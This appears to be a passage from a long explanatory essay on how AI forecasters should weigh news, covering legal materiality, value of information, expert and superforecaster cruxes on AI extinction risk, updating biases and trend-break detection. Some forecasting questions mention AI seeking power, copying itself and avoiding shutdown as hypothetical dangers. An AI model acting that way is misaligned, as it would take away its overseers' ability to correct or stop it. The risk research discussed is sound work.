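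The statement had prominently disclosed to TSC's shareholders National's 34% stake, its five nominees among TSC's ten directors, and the chairman's job as National's president. The Court therefore refused to rule, without a trial, that the missing title was material. It added that omitting the stake and the five nominees would certainly have been material. A forecaster does much the same when she judges each new item in light of the evidence she has already counted.

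Twelve years later, in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the Court considered events that may never happen. Shareholders had sold their stock while their company publicly denied that it was discussing a merger. The Court held that the importance of early merger talks depends on how probable the merger is and how much it would mean for the company. The encyclopedia entry *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, from NYU Law, interprets this as probability multiplied by magnitude. Talks with a small chance of success can therefore be material if success would transform the company.

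In 2011 the Court also unanimously rejected the argument that a drug's side effects can never be material until the evidence for them is statistically significant, according to the law firm Pillsbury's note *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*. Forecasters can likewise treat evidence as important before it is statistically significant, because a few incidents may be too few for a significance test and still be several times more probable on one hypothesis than on another.

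Multiplying an event's probability by its magnitude measures how important the event is, but a forecaster needs to know how important the news about it is. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm and she thinks it 10% likely. The expected harm is 10 units whether or not anything happened this week. If news raises the probability to 12%, the expected harm rises by 2 units, and she should weigh that increase against the trouble of revising her plans.

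The legal standard also differs from what forecasters need in other ways. TSC's shareholders all faced the same vote, so the Court could imagine one reasonable shareholder. The readers of an AI forecast include students, investors and ministers, who face different decisions. The Court also resolved doubts in favour of shareholders because managers control what the statement contains. If a forecaster resolved every doubt in favour of updating, their forecasts would drift in the direction most of the news supported.

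Lastly, judges prefer to decide what is material case by case, after the fact and with lawyers arguing both sides. A forecaster makes this judgment about her own forecasts, and she can easily call exciting news important after reading it, so she does better to set a threshold beforehand. In AI forecasting, a material development is news that moves a forecast by more than that threshold, or by enough to change a decision that depends on the forecast.

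### How much an indicator could teach a forecaster

A forecaster can also estimate how informative a piece of news will be before it arrives. Suppose she gives a target event a 20% chance. She also has an indicator, an observable result named in advance, which she thinks has a 30% chance of occurring. If it occurs, she would raise her forecast for the target to 40%. By the conservation of expected evidence, if it does not occur, she must lower her forecast to (20% − 0.3 × 40%) ÷ 0.7, or 11.4%.

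| | Indicator occurs | Indicator does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Target's new probability | 40% | 11.4% |
| Change, in points | +20 | −8.6 |
| Change squared | 400 | 73 |

One way to score the indicator is to average the squared changes in her forecast, which gives about 171. An oracle who revealed whether the target event will happen would move her forecast by 80 points one time in five and by 20 points otherwise, an average squared change of 1,600. The indicator therefore provides 171/1,600, or about 11%, of the maximum possible information.

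FRI calls its own version of this the value of information. It uses logarithms instead of squares. If p is the target's current probability and q its probability after the news, the gain from that news is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is how much better the forecaster expects to do, under a standard scoring rule, by forecasting q instead of p. FRI averages the gain over the two outcomes and divides by the most that anyone could gain, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). In the worked case the gains are 0.105 and 0.026, their average is 0.050 and the maximum is 0.500, so the indicator scores 9.9%.

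The two versions nearly agree here, but they can differ widely for rare events. The eighth superforecaster in the extinction study gave the disempowerment warning shot only a 0.5% chance, and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For this person, the indicator carried 25% of the maximum information under FRI's logarithmic formula, but only about 5% when measured by squared changes. The logarithmic formula gives much more weight to an event that would multiply a tiny probability by a hundred.

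Neither version measures an indicator's effect on decisions. Decision theorists usually use "value of information" to mean how much better a choice turns out, on average, when the person choosing knows the answer first. Suppose the target event would cost an organisation 100 units, and protection that prevents the whole loss costs 30. At a 20% probability, the expected loss is 20, so the organisation doesn't buy protection. If the indicator occurs, the probability rises to 40% and the expected loss to 40, so buying protection saves 10 on average. The indicator has a 30% chance of occurring, so learning its outcome before deciding is worth 3 units. If protection costs 50 or 5 instead, the indicator is worth nothing to the organisation, although it still scores 11%, because the organisation would decline protection at 50 and buy it at 5 whether or not the indicator occurs.

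### What people say would change their minds about AI risk

In real forecasts of AI risk, few indicators are nearly as informative as the one in the worked case. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, and then for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. Interviewees earned $1,000 if their idea became one of the most valuable questions. Each person's answers formed a "conditional tree", in which each branch is an event labeled with the probability of extinction if that event occurs.

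The team turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question to help narrow the list, then around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered random subsets of the questions. The superforecasters had put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts had put it at about 17%. The table shows some of the scores, calculated with FRI's formula.

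| Indicator | Chance, according to superforecasters | Extinction risk multiplies by | Share of maximum information, superforecasters | Share of maximum information, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
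| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| An AI passes a particular Turing test, before 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Turing test question came from public forecasting platforms, where it was one of the most popular questions about AI. McCaslin and colleagues compared ten such questions with 13 of their own, and nine of theirs scored higher than every popular one. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. Popularity on a platform is a poor guide to what would change a forecast of extinction, since people often follow a question because they care about the answer itself.

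The ranking within the table is much less reliable. The warning shot ranks second because one person's answer gave it a score of 25%, and without that answer its average would be about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual indicators was statistically significant. The forecasters were also predicting how their own views would change, and nobody can check those predictions until the questions resolve. Between surveys in July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been events between the surveys or simply the exercise of thinking through scenarios. Only two of the indicators the group had rated would have multiplied its average forecast by that much.

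For the experts, no indicator resolving by 2030 scored above 1.3%. Their two highest-scoring questions were about 2070. The first (14.7%) was whether any AI would by then be both generally capable and demonstrably aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The second (10.2%) was whether AI investment would be high while safety was going badly. If the experts are right about what would change their minds, most of the evidence that could settle their view of extinction risk is decades away, and a typical week's news should hardly affect that view.

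FRI's other study tested whether near-term evidence could bring two camps together. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for "cruxes", indicators that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics'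 arguments.

The best crux for narrowing the gap between sceptical and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if one did, and the concerned participants less so as years passed without such a finding. Even so, the participants' conditional forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5 for a typical pair.

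This is partly because a sceptic at 0.12% can multiply the forecast by ten and still close only about one percentage point of the gap. The two camps were also mostly uncertain about different things. The sceptics' most informative questions were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment research. At least half of each group did have some question that was 5–10% as informative as an oracle that reveals the outcome. For a sceptic at 1%, that could mean an indicator with a one-in-five chance of raising the forecast to 3.4% and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to 0.4%.

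Progress in AI's abilities and its near-term economic effects, which produce most of the headlines, were generally weak cruxes. The concerned and sceptical camps already agreed about much of this, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450.

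These low scores apply to forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. A result in automated coding that barely changes a sceptic's probability of extinction could still move her forecast date for the Automated Coder (AC) by a year.

### Finding the input that the news changes

To score an indicator, a forecaster needs to know what the target's probability would be if the indicator occurred. If her forecast comes from a model, she can calculate this using sensitivity analysis, which means changing the input that the news bears on and seeing how much the output changes.

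A very simple model of AI progress has three inputs: today's time horizon, the horizon that some milestone requires, and the time a horizon takes to double. The wait is then

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Going from a 3-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of full-time work, takes 9.4 doublings. That would take about 52 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months, or about 38 months if each takes 4. Requiring a 6,000-hour horizon, or three working years, adds 1.6 doublings.

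| Doubling time | 6,000 hours required | 2,000 hours required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 60.3 months | 51.6 months |
| 4 months | 43.9 months | 37.5 months |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the number of doublings remaining. If the required horizon is 6,000 hours, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the forecast date forward by about 16 months. Then cutting the requirement by two-thirds, to 2,000 hours, brings it forward by only about 6 more. A new AI model that unexpectedly doubles the current horizon, without changing the rate afterwards, saves one doubling time, or 4 to 5.5 months. Shortening the doubling time by just half a month saves nearly as much, so a forecaster using this model should give more weight to whether a record changes the trend than to the record itself.

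Sensitivity analysis also shows where existing uncertainty matters more than new data. If a forecaster doesn't know whether the milestone requires a horizon of 200 hours or 6,000, the uncertainty covers almost five doublings, or about 20 months at the faster rate, and new measurements of the current horizon won't remove it.

The AI Futures Project's update of 2 April 2026 changed both inputs in the table. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

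With both of Kokotajlo's changes, the simple formula gives a date almost 23 months earlier, but his median moved by roughly a year and a half. One likely reason is that his full model lets AI speed up AI research. This makes the last doublings the quickest, so removing them saves less time than the formula assumes. In Lifland's case, shortening each doubling by one month saves only 11 months if 11 doublings remain, but his median moved by about a year and a half without any change to the required horizon. His full model must be more sensitive to the doubling time than the formula is, or the other changes in the update contributed to the shift.

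There were several such changes. The group switched to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and revised its estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers. METR's new version showed a faster trend than the old one, so part of the shorter doubling time came from better measurement of past models, not from anything new that AI had done. (Whether the doubling time has really changed is a question about telling trends from noise.)

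Kokotajlo's forecast uses Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence twice, as a data point on the horizon trend and as a reason to lower the requirement. Using it twice is legitimate if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested. If it impressed him because it could do long tasks, the trend already included most of that evidence, and lowering the requirement partly counted it again. The published explanation is too short to tell which was the case.

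The group also mentioned evidence that fits neither input. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Events were moving about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, a pace that would bring AC in 2028. Some company researchers whom the group respects still expected automated research even sooner than the group did. The forecasters gave this last point little weight because many other researchers disagree. They still counted it slightly in favour of AC by 2029, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had expected AC by then, that would have been a good argument against it.

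### The same news for two different readers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group's old computer systems are safe until AI can carry out attacks that would take a skilled hacker 40 hours, and that AI can now carry out three-hour ones. The length of attack AI can manage must double 3.7 times to reach 40 hours. If each doubling takes 5.5 months, the hospitals have about 21 months, and replacing the systems takes 18. Then convincing evidence arrives that each doubling takes 4 months. The hospitals now have 15 months, so the replacement will finish three months late. They should hire more engineers, or disconnect the most exposed systems first.

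Another forecaster reads the same evidence in late 2026. She has put a 90% chance on AI reaching a 2,000-hour horizon by the end of 2040. AI would reach it in 2031 on the old trend and around the start of 2030 on the new one, both about ten years before her deadline. Her remaining 10% covers possibilities such as a long halt to development, or tasks of that length being beyond any method now in use, and a shorter doubling time does little to change how likely those are. She might move to 91%, which is immaterial if she set five points in advance as the smallest change that matters.

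By contrast, if a treaty stopped companies from training larger models from 2029 onwards, the reader forecasting 2040 would have to lower her forecast a lot. The hospitals would carry on as planned because their deadline is in 2028.

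## Why striking news gets too much weight and slow change too little

Few forecasters work out a likelihood ratio for every item they read. They usually judge by feel how much a piece of news should change their forecasts. Psychologists and economists have found that people who judge this way tend to overreact to weak evidence, especially if it is striking, and underreact to strong evidence that builds up slowly.

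### Five heads in five spins

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin demonstrated this with coins in a study published in 1992. The numbers here come from an early manuscript of the study, included in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They then saw the results of between 3 and 33 spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers won $20.

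Each head multiplies the odds of a bias towards heads by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters.

| Result | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |

Tversky and Griffin call the proportion of heads the strength of the evidence and the number of spins its weight. In their statistical analysis, Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence, but strength affected the students' answers nearly six times as much as weight did. That ratio is imprecise because it comes from only sixteen people.

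In AI forecasting, a model suddenly solving a famous problem is like the five straight heads, while a long series of results that each slightly beat the old trend is like the 19 heads in 33 spins. The series can be equally good evidence of faster progress, even though no single result in it would make a headline.

Two further experiments examined people's neglect of base rates and rival hypotheses. In one, 40 students learned how common each type of coin was before they saw any spins. When only one coin in ten favoured heads, seven heads in ten spins should have left the probability of a heads bias at 36%, but the median answer was 60%. In the other, 50 students saw seven heads in twelve spins and judged whether the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the rival type landed heads half the time, the correct answer was 54% and the median answer was 55%. The correct answer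 rose to 95% when the rival landed heads only a quarter of the time, but the median rose only to 65%. The students seem to have asked how well the spins fitted the 60% coin and largely ignored how badly they fitted the rival. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she asks only whether a new model fits the hypothesis that AI research is accelerating.

### How strong evidence must be before people underreact

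Most of the older experiments used fairly strong evidence and found that people updated too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) also tested weaker evidence, showing 500 people signals of 16 strengths. Each person started at even odds between two possibilities, then saw a signal that had a stated probability of pointing to the right one, such as 55% or 80%. A Bayesian would then assign that same probability to the possibility the signal pointed to.

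People moved too far when the signal was less than 60% reliable and not far enough when it was more than about 67% reliable. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that the switch comes at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8:1. If S is the logarithm of the true ratio, the strength that people on average perceive is

0.88 × S^0.76

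which gives the following ratios.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.1:1 | 1.16:1 |
| 1.8:1 | 1.8:1 |
| 3:1 | 2.6:1 |
| 10:1 | 5.3:1 |

The error at 1.1:1 is small for a single item but accumulates over many. Suppose a forecaster at 20% reads ten independent items that each justify an upward update of 1.1:1. Together they justify 2.6:1, which should take her to 39%. If she reacts to each one as people did in the experiment, she reaches 52%.

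She could also underreact to the same ten items taken together. When Augenblick and colleagues varied the number of signals, people responded too little to the number. Someone who follows the news daily might therefore overreact to each item, while someone who reads about all ten in a yearly review might underreact to the whole. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Reading AI news every day while skipping the long evaluations is a similar mistake.

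Practice helped somewhat, as people made smaller errors in both directions later in the experiment. Both kinds of error were also smaller among people who scored higher on a test of whether they check their first intuitions.

### Noticing that something has changed

The rate of AI progress may change, unlike a coin's bias. Massey and Wu (2005) studied how well people notice a change in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer draws balls from a mostly red urn and may, before any draw, switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants know how likely a switch is and how much the urns differ. A blue ball is a noisy signal of a switch if the urns are 60% and 40% red, and a precise one if they are 90% and 10% red.

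In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball drawn from an urn and earned nine cents for every correct prediction. They should have predicted blue as soon as a switch to the mostly blue urn was more likely than not. When the urns were similar and switches were rare, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was 11% on average. When the urns were very different and switches were common, they waited until it was 90%. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react to the signals they see and pay too little attention to how reliable those signals are and how often the source changes.

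People were more cautious overall in another experiment, in which 40 participants stated the probability of a switch after every ball. In 11 of the 12 conditions, they raised their estimates too little after a blue ball. Where change was most likely and the signals most precise, a blue ball should typically have added 23 points, and they added 12. Where change was rarest and the signals noisiest, it should have added about 6 points, and they added 2. The shortfall was smaller in the second case, as system neglect implies. Massey and Wu suggest that people who adjust a number stay too close to their last answer, while a choice between red and blue does not allow small adjustments. If so, a commentator who has to declare that AI has "hit a wall" or "taken off" will be more prone to overreact than someone revising a probability from 20% to 23%.

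*Demand Forecasting Behavior* reports a similar result from a laboratory study of people forecasting from a series of past values. Participants overreacted to their own forecast errors when the series was stable and underreacted when it was changeable. The overreaction hurt their performance more than the underreaction did.

To correct for system neglect, an AI forecaster has to judge how often the rate of progress changes and how precisely her evidence measures it. If she thinks the rate rarely changes and a single benchmark is a noisy measure of it, she should suspect that she is overreacting to a record score. If she thinks AI is starting to speed up its own development and she has a precise measure of overall progress, she should suspect that she is updating too slowly. Forecasters who disagree about these conditions will therefore also disagree about which bias to correct.

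### Testing for too much movement

Unlike in a laboratory experiment, where the researcher knows the correct answer, nobody knows the correct probability of AGI by 2030, but we can still check whether someone's forecasts move too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops a test based on the idea that a Bayesian changes her mind only when she learns something, so on average she should also become more certain.

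They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the conservation of expected evidence, which requires her later probability q to average out to p. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), equals the same amount.

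The forecaster in the first section who was waiting for a report on AI acceleration passes the test. She was at 20%, and expected a 28% chance of moving to 43% and a 72% chance of moving to 11%. Her average squared movement is 0.020, which equals the average drop in her uncertainty, from 0.160 to 0.140.

Now take two forecasters who both start at even odds and make three updates:

| | Start | First update | Second update | Third update | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
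|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 70% | 45% | 60% | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Ben | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.030 | 0.090 |

Anna's movement is 0.2² + 0.25² + 0.15². She moved a lot and ended almost as unsure as she began, which is a sign of overreaction. Ben moved only a third as much as his gain in certainty would imply, which suggests he should have reached 80% sooner. But either path could be due to chance, because a perfect Bayesian sometimes gets contradictory evidence or several agreeing items in a row. The equality holds only on average, so the test needs many questions.

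Augenblick and colleagues had enough data to apply it to more than 20,000 sporting events and to 955 expiry dates of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. When the outcome was far off and a day's news was not very informative, the probabilities implied by market prices moved too much. Close to the outcome, when news was more informative, they tended to move too little, just as people did in the experiment. Traders had real money at stake, so the biases are not limited to students earning small prizes. However, the prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, not only their beliefs.

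The test gave a more extreme result when Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied it to a survey of what Americans expected to earn. They found more than five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless answers can inflate this ratio, since a person who learns nothing but types 40% one month and 50% the next adds movement without reducing uncertainty. Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

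Nobody appears to have published this test for AGI questions on forecasting platforms. Running it would require converting the forecasts, because Metaculus forecasters predict a date, while the test uses the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, over time. Forecasts for different years move together, so testing several years provides little more evidence than testing one. The platform's combined forecast can also move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. Until someone has better data, the long-dated options are perhaps the closest comparison, and they give reason to suspect that forecasts of distant AI milestones move too much in response to an ordinary week's news.

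*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first judgment or to change it rarely and by a lot. Part of the small-step forecasters' advantage came from better initial forecasts, which need less correction, so shrinking every update would not by itself make a forecaster accurate. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10:1 deserves a large update from any forecaster.

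### Dramatic events that were always possible

Some news is striking because journalists looked for the strangest thing that happened. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* shows that among eight billion people, something with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to each person every month happens eight times a month. If one in a million conversations with a chatbot goes alarmingly wrong and its users have a hundred million conversations a day, there will be a hundred alarming transcripts every day. Readers who see one of them in a newspaper learn almost nothing about how often the chatbot fails. A single case is useful mainly for showing that something can happen at all.

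In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander argues more broadly that forecasters should already have given some probability to terrible but possible events, so when one occurs they should barely change their view of how common such events are. His main example is whether the COVID pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Suppose a forecaster thinks two theories are equally likely, one in which the chance of a pandemic from a lab leak is 33% per decade and one in which it is 10%. Her overall estimate is about 21% per decade. Proof that COVID leaked from a laboratory should raise it to 27.5%, and proof that it didn't should lower it to 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too.

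People who update strongly on single events can also draw opposite lessons from successive events. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by a prominent member, people told the movement to call out suspicious chief executives early and insist on strong boards. Then OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of deceptive behaviour, fired him and had to take him back. The lesson now seemed to be that nobody should accuse a chief executive without clear proof, and that strong boards are dangerous.

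Alexander's conclusion depends on how uncertain the forecaster was about the rate. In the laboratory example, the two theories' rates differ by a factor of about three. If one theory instead gives 50% per decade and the other 1%, the overall probability starts at 25.5%, not far from Alexander's figure. But one event now raises it to 49%, because it makes the lower rate very unlikely, and a decade without one lowers it to 17%. Alexander's argument works well for mass shootings in America, of which there have been more than a hundred, but less well for a first serious accident of some new kind caused by AI, because forecasters have little past data and can reasonably disagree about the rate by a factor of fifty.

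It also fails if the forecaster had not considered the event, since she then has no earlier probability for it and has learned that her models leave things out. Alexander accepts this exception, and also accepts large updates after events the forecaster had thought almost impossible. In practice, anyone can claim afterwards to have allowed for an event, so a forecaster who barely updates after a disaster should be able to point to the probability she wrote down for it beforehand.

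Alexander thinks dramatic events matter much more for coordination than for belief. Many people in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse there before the accusations against Harvey Weinstein, but the scandal convinced those who wanted to act that others would join them. An AI accident could do the same for supporters of regulation. Forecasters might then need to make a small update on how dangerous AI is and a large one on whether governments will restrict it.

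In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes accepting in the abstract that very capable AI may come and be dangerous, but only feeling that it is real after encountering an impressive system. Such a foreseeable reaction violates the conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She also sees a 50% chance that within a few years she will be talking to a system smarter than she is, and expects that she would then raise her estimate to 25%. Even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, her probability today should be at least 0.5 × 25%, or 12.5%. She should therefore raise her forecast now, unless she thinks her future self would be overreacting.

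Carlsmith's advice fits with Alexander's because a forecaster who updates early on a foreseeable event has less need to update when it occurs. A forecaster who ignores such events until they happen will underreact for years and then overreact in a week.

### Have AI forecasters been too slow?

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey covers 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Although half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

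Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The forecasts were too high on some other questions. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, they forecast a top score of 88%, and the best model scored 81%. They overestimated a public outcry and underestimated steadily growing sales, which fits the bias this section describes, but two questions are weak evidence for it.

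Todd's October 2026 scoring adds results from LEAP, FRI's forecasting panel, which he joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23%, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
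| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

More than 1,000 AI researchers did worse in a December 2024 survey. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI seems to have done this in 2026. But most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. According to Todd, a reader who took a company leader's "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

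Accuracy depended heavily on who made the forecasts. The respondents in Epoch AI's review were almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, while most of the LEAP panel expected a score below that level even at the end of 2026. But within Epoch AI's sample, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about who is right on when AGI will arrive.

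A forecast can turn out too low because the forecaster underreacted to news or because progress surprised her. Todd's account of his own errors helps to separate the two. In early 2025 he could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but he did not know whether it would stay fast or return to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was reasonable if he thought both outcomes equally likely, although he now says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

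Todd's other mistake is a clearer case of giving slow change too little weight. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees two points of progress and expects about two more. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

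### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Published dates for AGI have moved back and forth. In 2023 and 2024, most well-known forecasters who have given at least two dates moved them earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and Todd was a rare exception in moving earlier. In the first four months of 2026, everyone in the group who changed their date moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because these forecasters define AGI differently and some have changed their definitions.

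One reversal is not much movement by the standard of Augenblick and Rabin's test, though it could look like Anna's path in the worked case, which had a lot of movement and little learning. Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation before 2029 from 25% to 15% during 2025, as the section on likelihood ratios described. If he had returned to 25% in 2026, his total movement would have been 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. A Bayesian who starts at 25% should expect total movement of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, by the time the question is settled. The round trip would have been about a tenth of that, so he could make nine of them without exceeding it.

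The evidence also changed direction. The explosive progress that some forecasters had thought possible in 2025 did not happen, and then Claude Opus 4.6 beat Greenblatt's trend in February 2026. Some of the later dates came from the AI Futures Project rebuilding its model rather than from news about AI.

This defence is weaker for people whose dates had never depended on a year of explosive progress. Time horizons doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024, so the slow-moving evidence pointed towards earlier dates. Median forecasts drift a little later as time passes without AGI, but a forecaster who moved hers much later mainly because GPT-5's launch was disappointing gave one striking event more weight than a year of measurements.

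## Telling a change of trend from noise

Whether forecasters were right to move their dates in 2025 and 2026 depends largely on whether the rate of AI progress had changed. A lasting change in the rate, called a trend break, calls for a much larger update than a single result that lands above an unchanged trend, but the two can look the same.

A faster rate shortens every remaining doubling. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away on a 7-month trend. A model one doubling above the trend line makes the expected date at most 7 months earlier, and less if part of the excess is measurement error. A switch to doubling every 4 months makes it two and a half years earlier.

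### How long the data take to decide

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting level and is comparing a 7-month doubling time with a 4-month one. Each measurement has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one doubling, so about two-thirds of measurements fall between half and twice the true value. The two lines move apart by 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.107, doublings a month. If a result lands exactly on the fast line, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fast hypothesis is

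exp(gap² ÷ 2)

where the gap is the distance between the lines, measured in units of the noise.

| Months since the start | Gap in doublings | Ratio for a result on the fast line | Ratio if the starting level is equally noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.2:1 | 1.1:1 |
| 12 | 1.29 | 2.3:1 | 1.5:1 |
| 24 | 2.57 | 27:1 | 5.2:1 |

After six months, even a result well above both lines provides little evidence. A result one doubling above the slow line favours the fast hypothesis by about 1.5:1, which would raise a forecaster's probability for that hypothesis from 20% to 28%. The two hypotheses' dates for the milestone are 30 months apart, so this eight-point increase makes her average date about two and a half months earlier.

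Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the wait, so it matters how noisy the measurements are. In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That is roughly one doubling either way, or a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The interval covers only chance variation in which tasks were included and how each attempt went. Real differences between companies' models and choices in the analysis add more scatter, so one doubling is a cautious but plausible estimate of the noise.

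More releases help, though the early ones add little because the lines are still close together. If one model comes out every three months, each lands on the fast line, and their errors are independent, the release at three months contributes a ratio of only 1.05:1, but the combined ratio reaches 4.7:1 after a year and 17:1 after fifteen months.

Shared errors can remove most of this benefit. Suppose four models come out around month 12 and their average result is on the fast line. If their errors are independent, the four results favour the fast hypothesis by 27:1. If half the variance of the error is common to all four, the ratio is 3.8:1, and adding more models released at that point could not raise it above 5.2:1. If all of the error is shared, four models provide no more evidence than one.

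METR's measurements share errors because the models take the same tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the collection had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 stood. If a few of those tasks suited AI unusually well, all of those models would have looked ahead of trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* similarly argues that the series shows a trend over years but is too noisy to show one over months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after GPT-4 and was plainly better, yet their confidence intervals overlap substantially.

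### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

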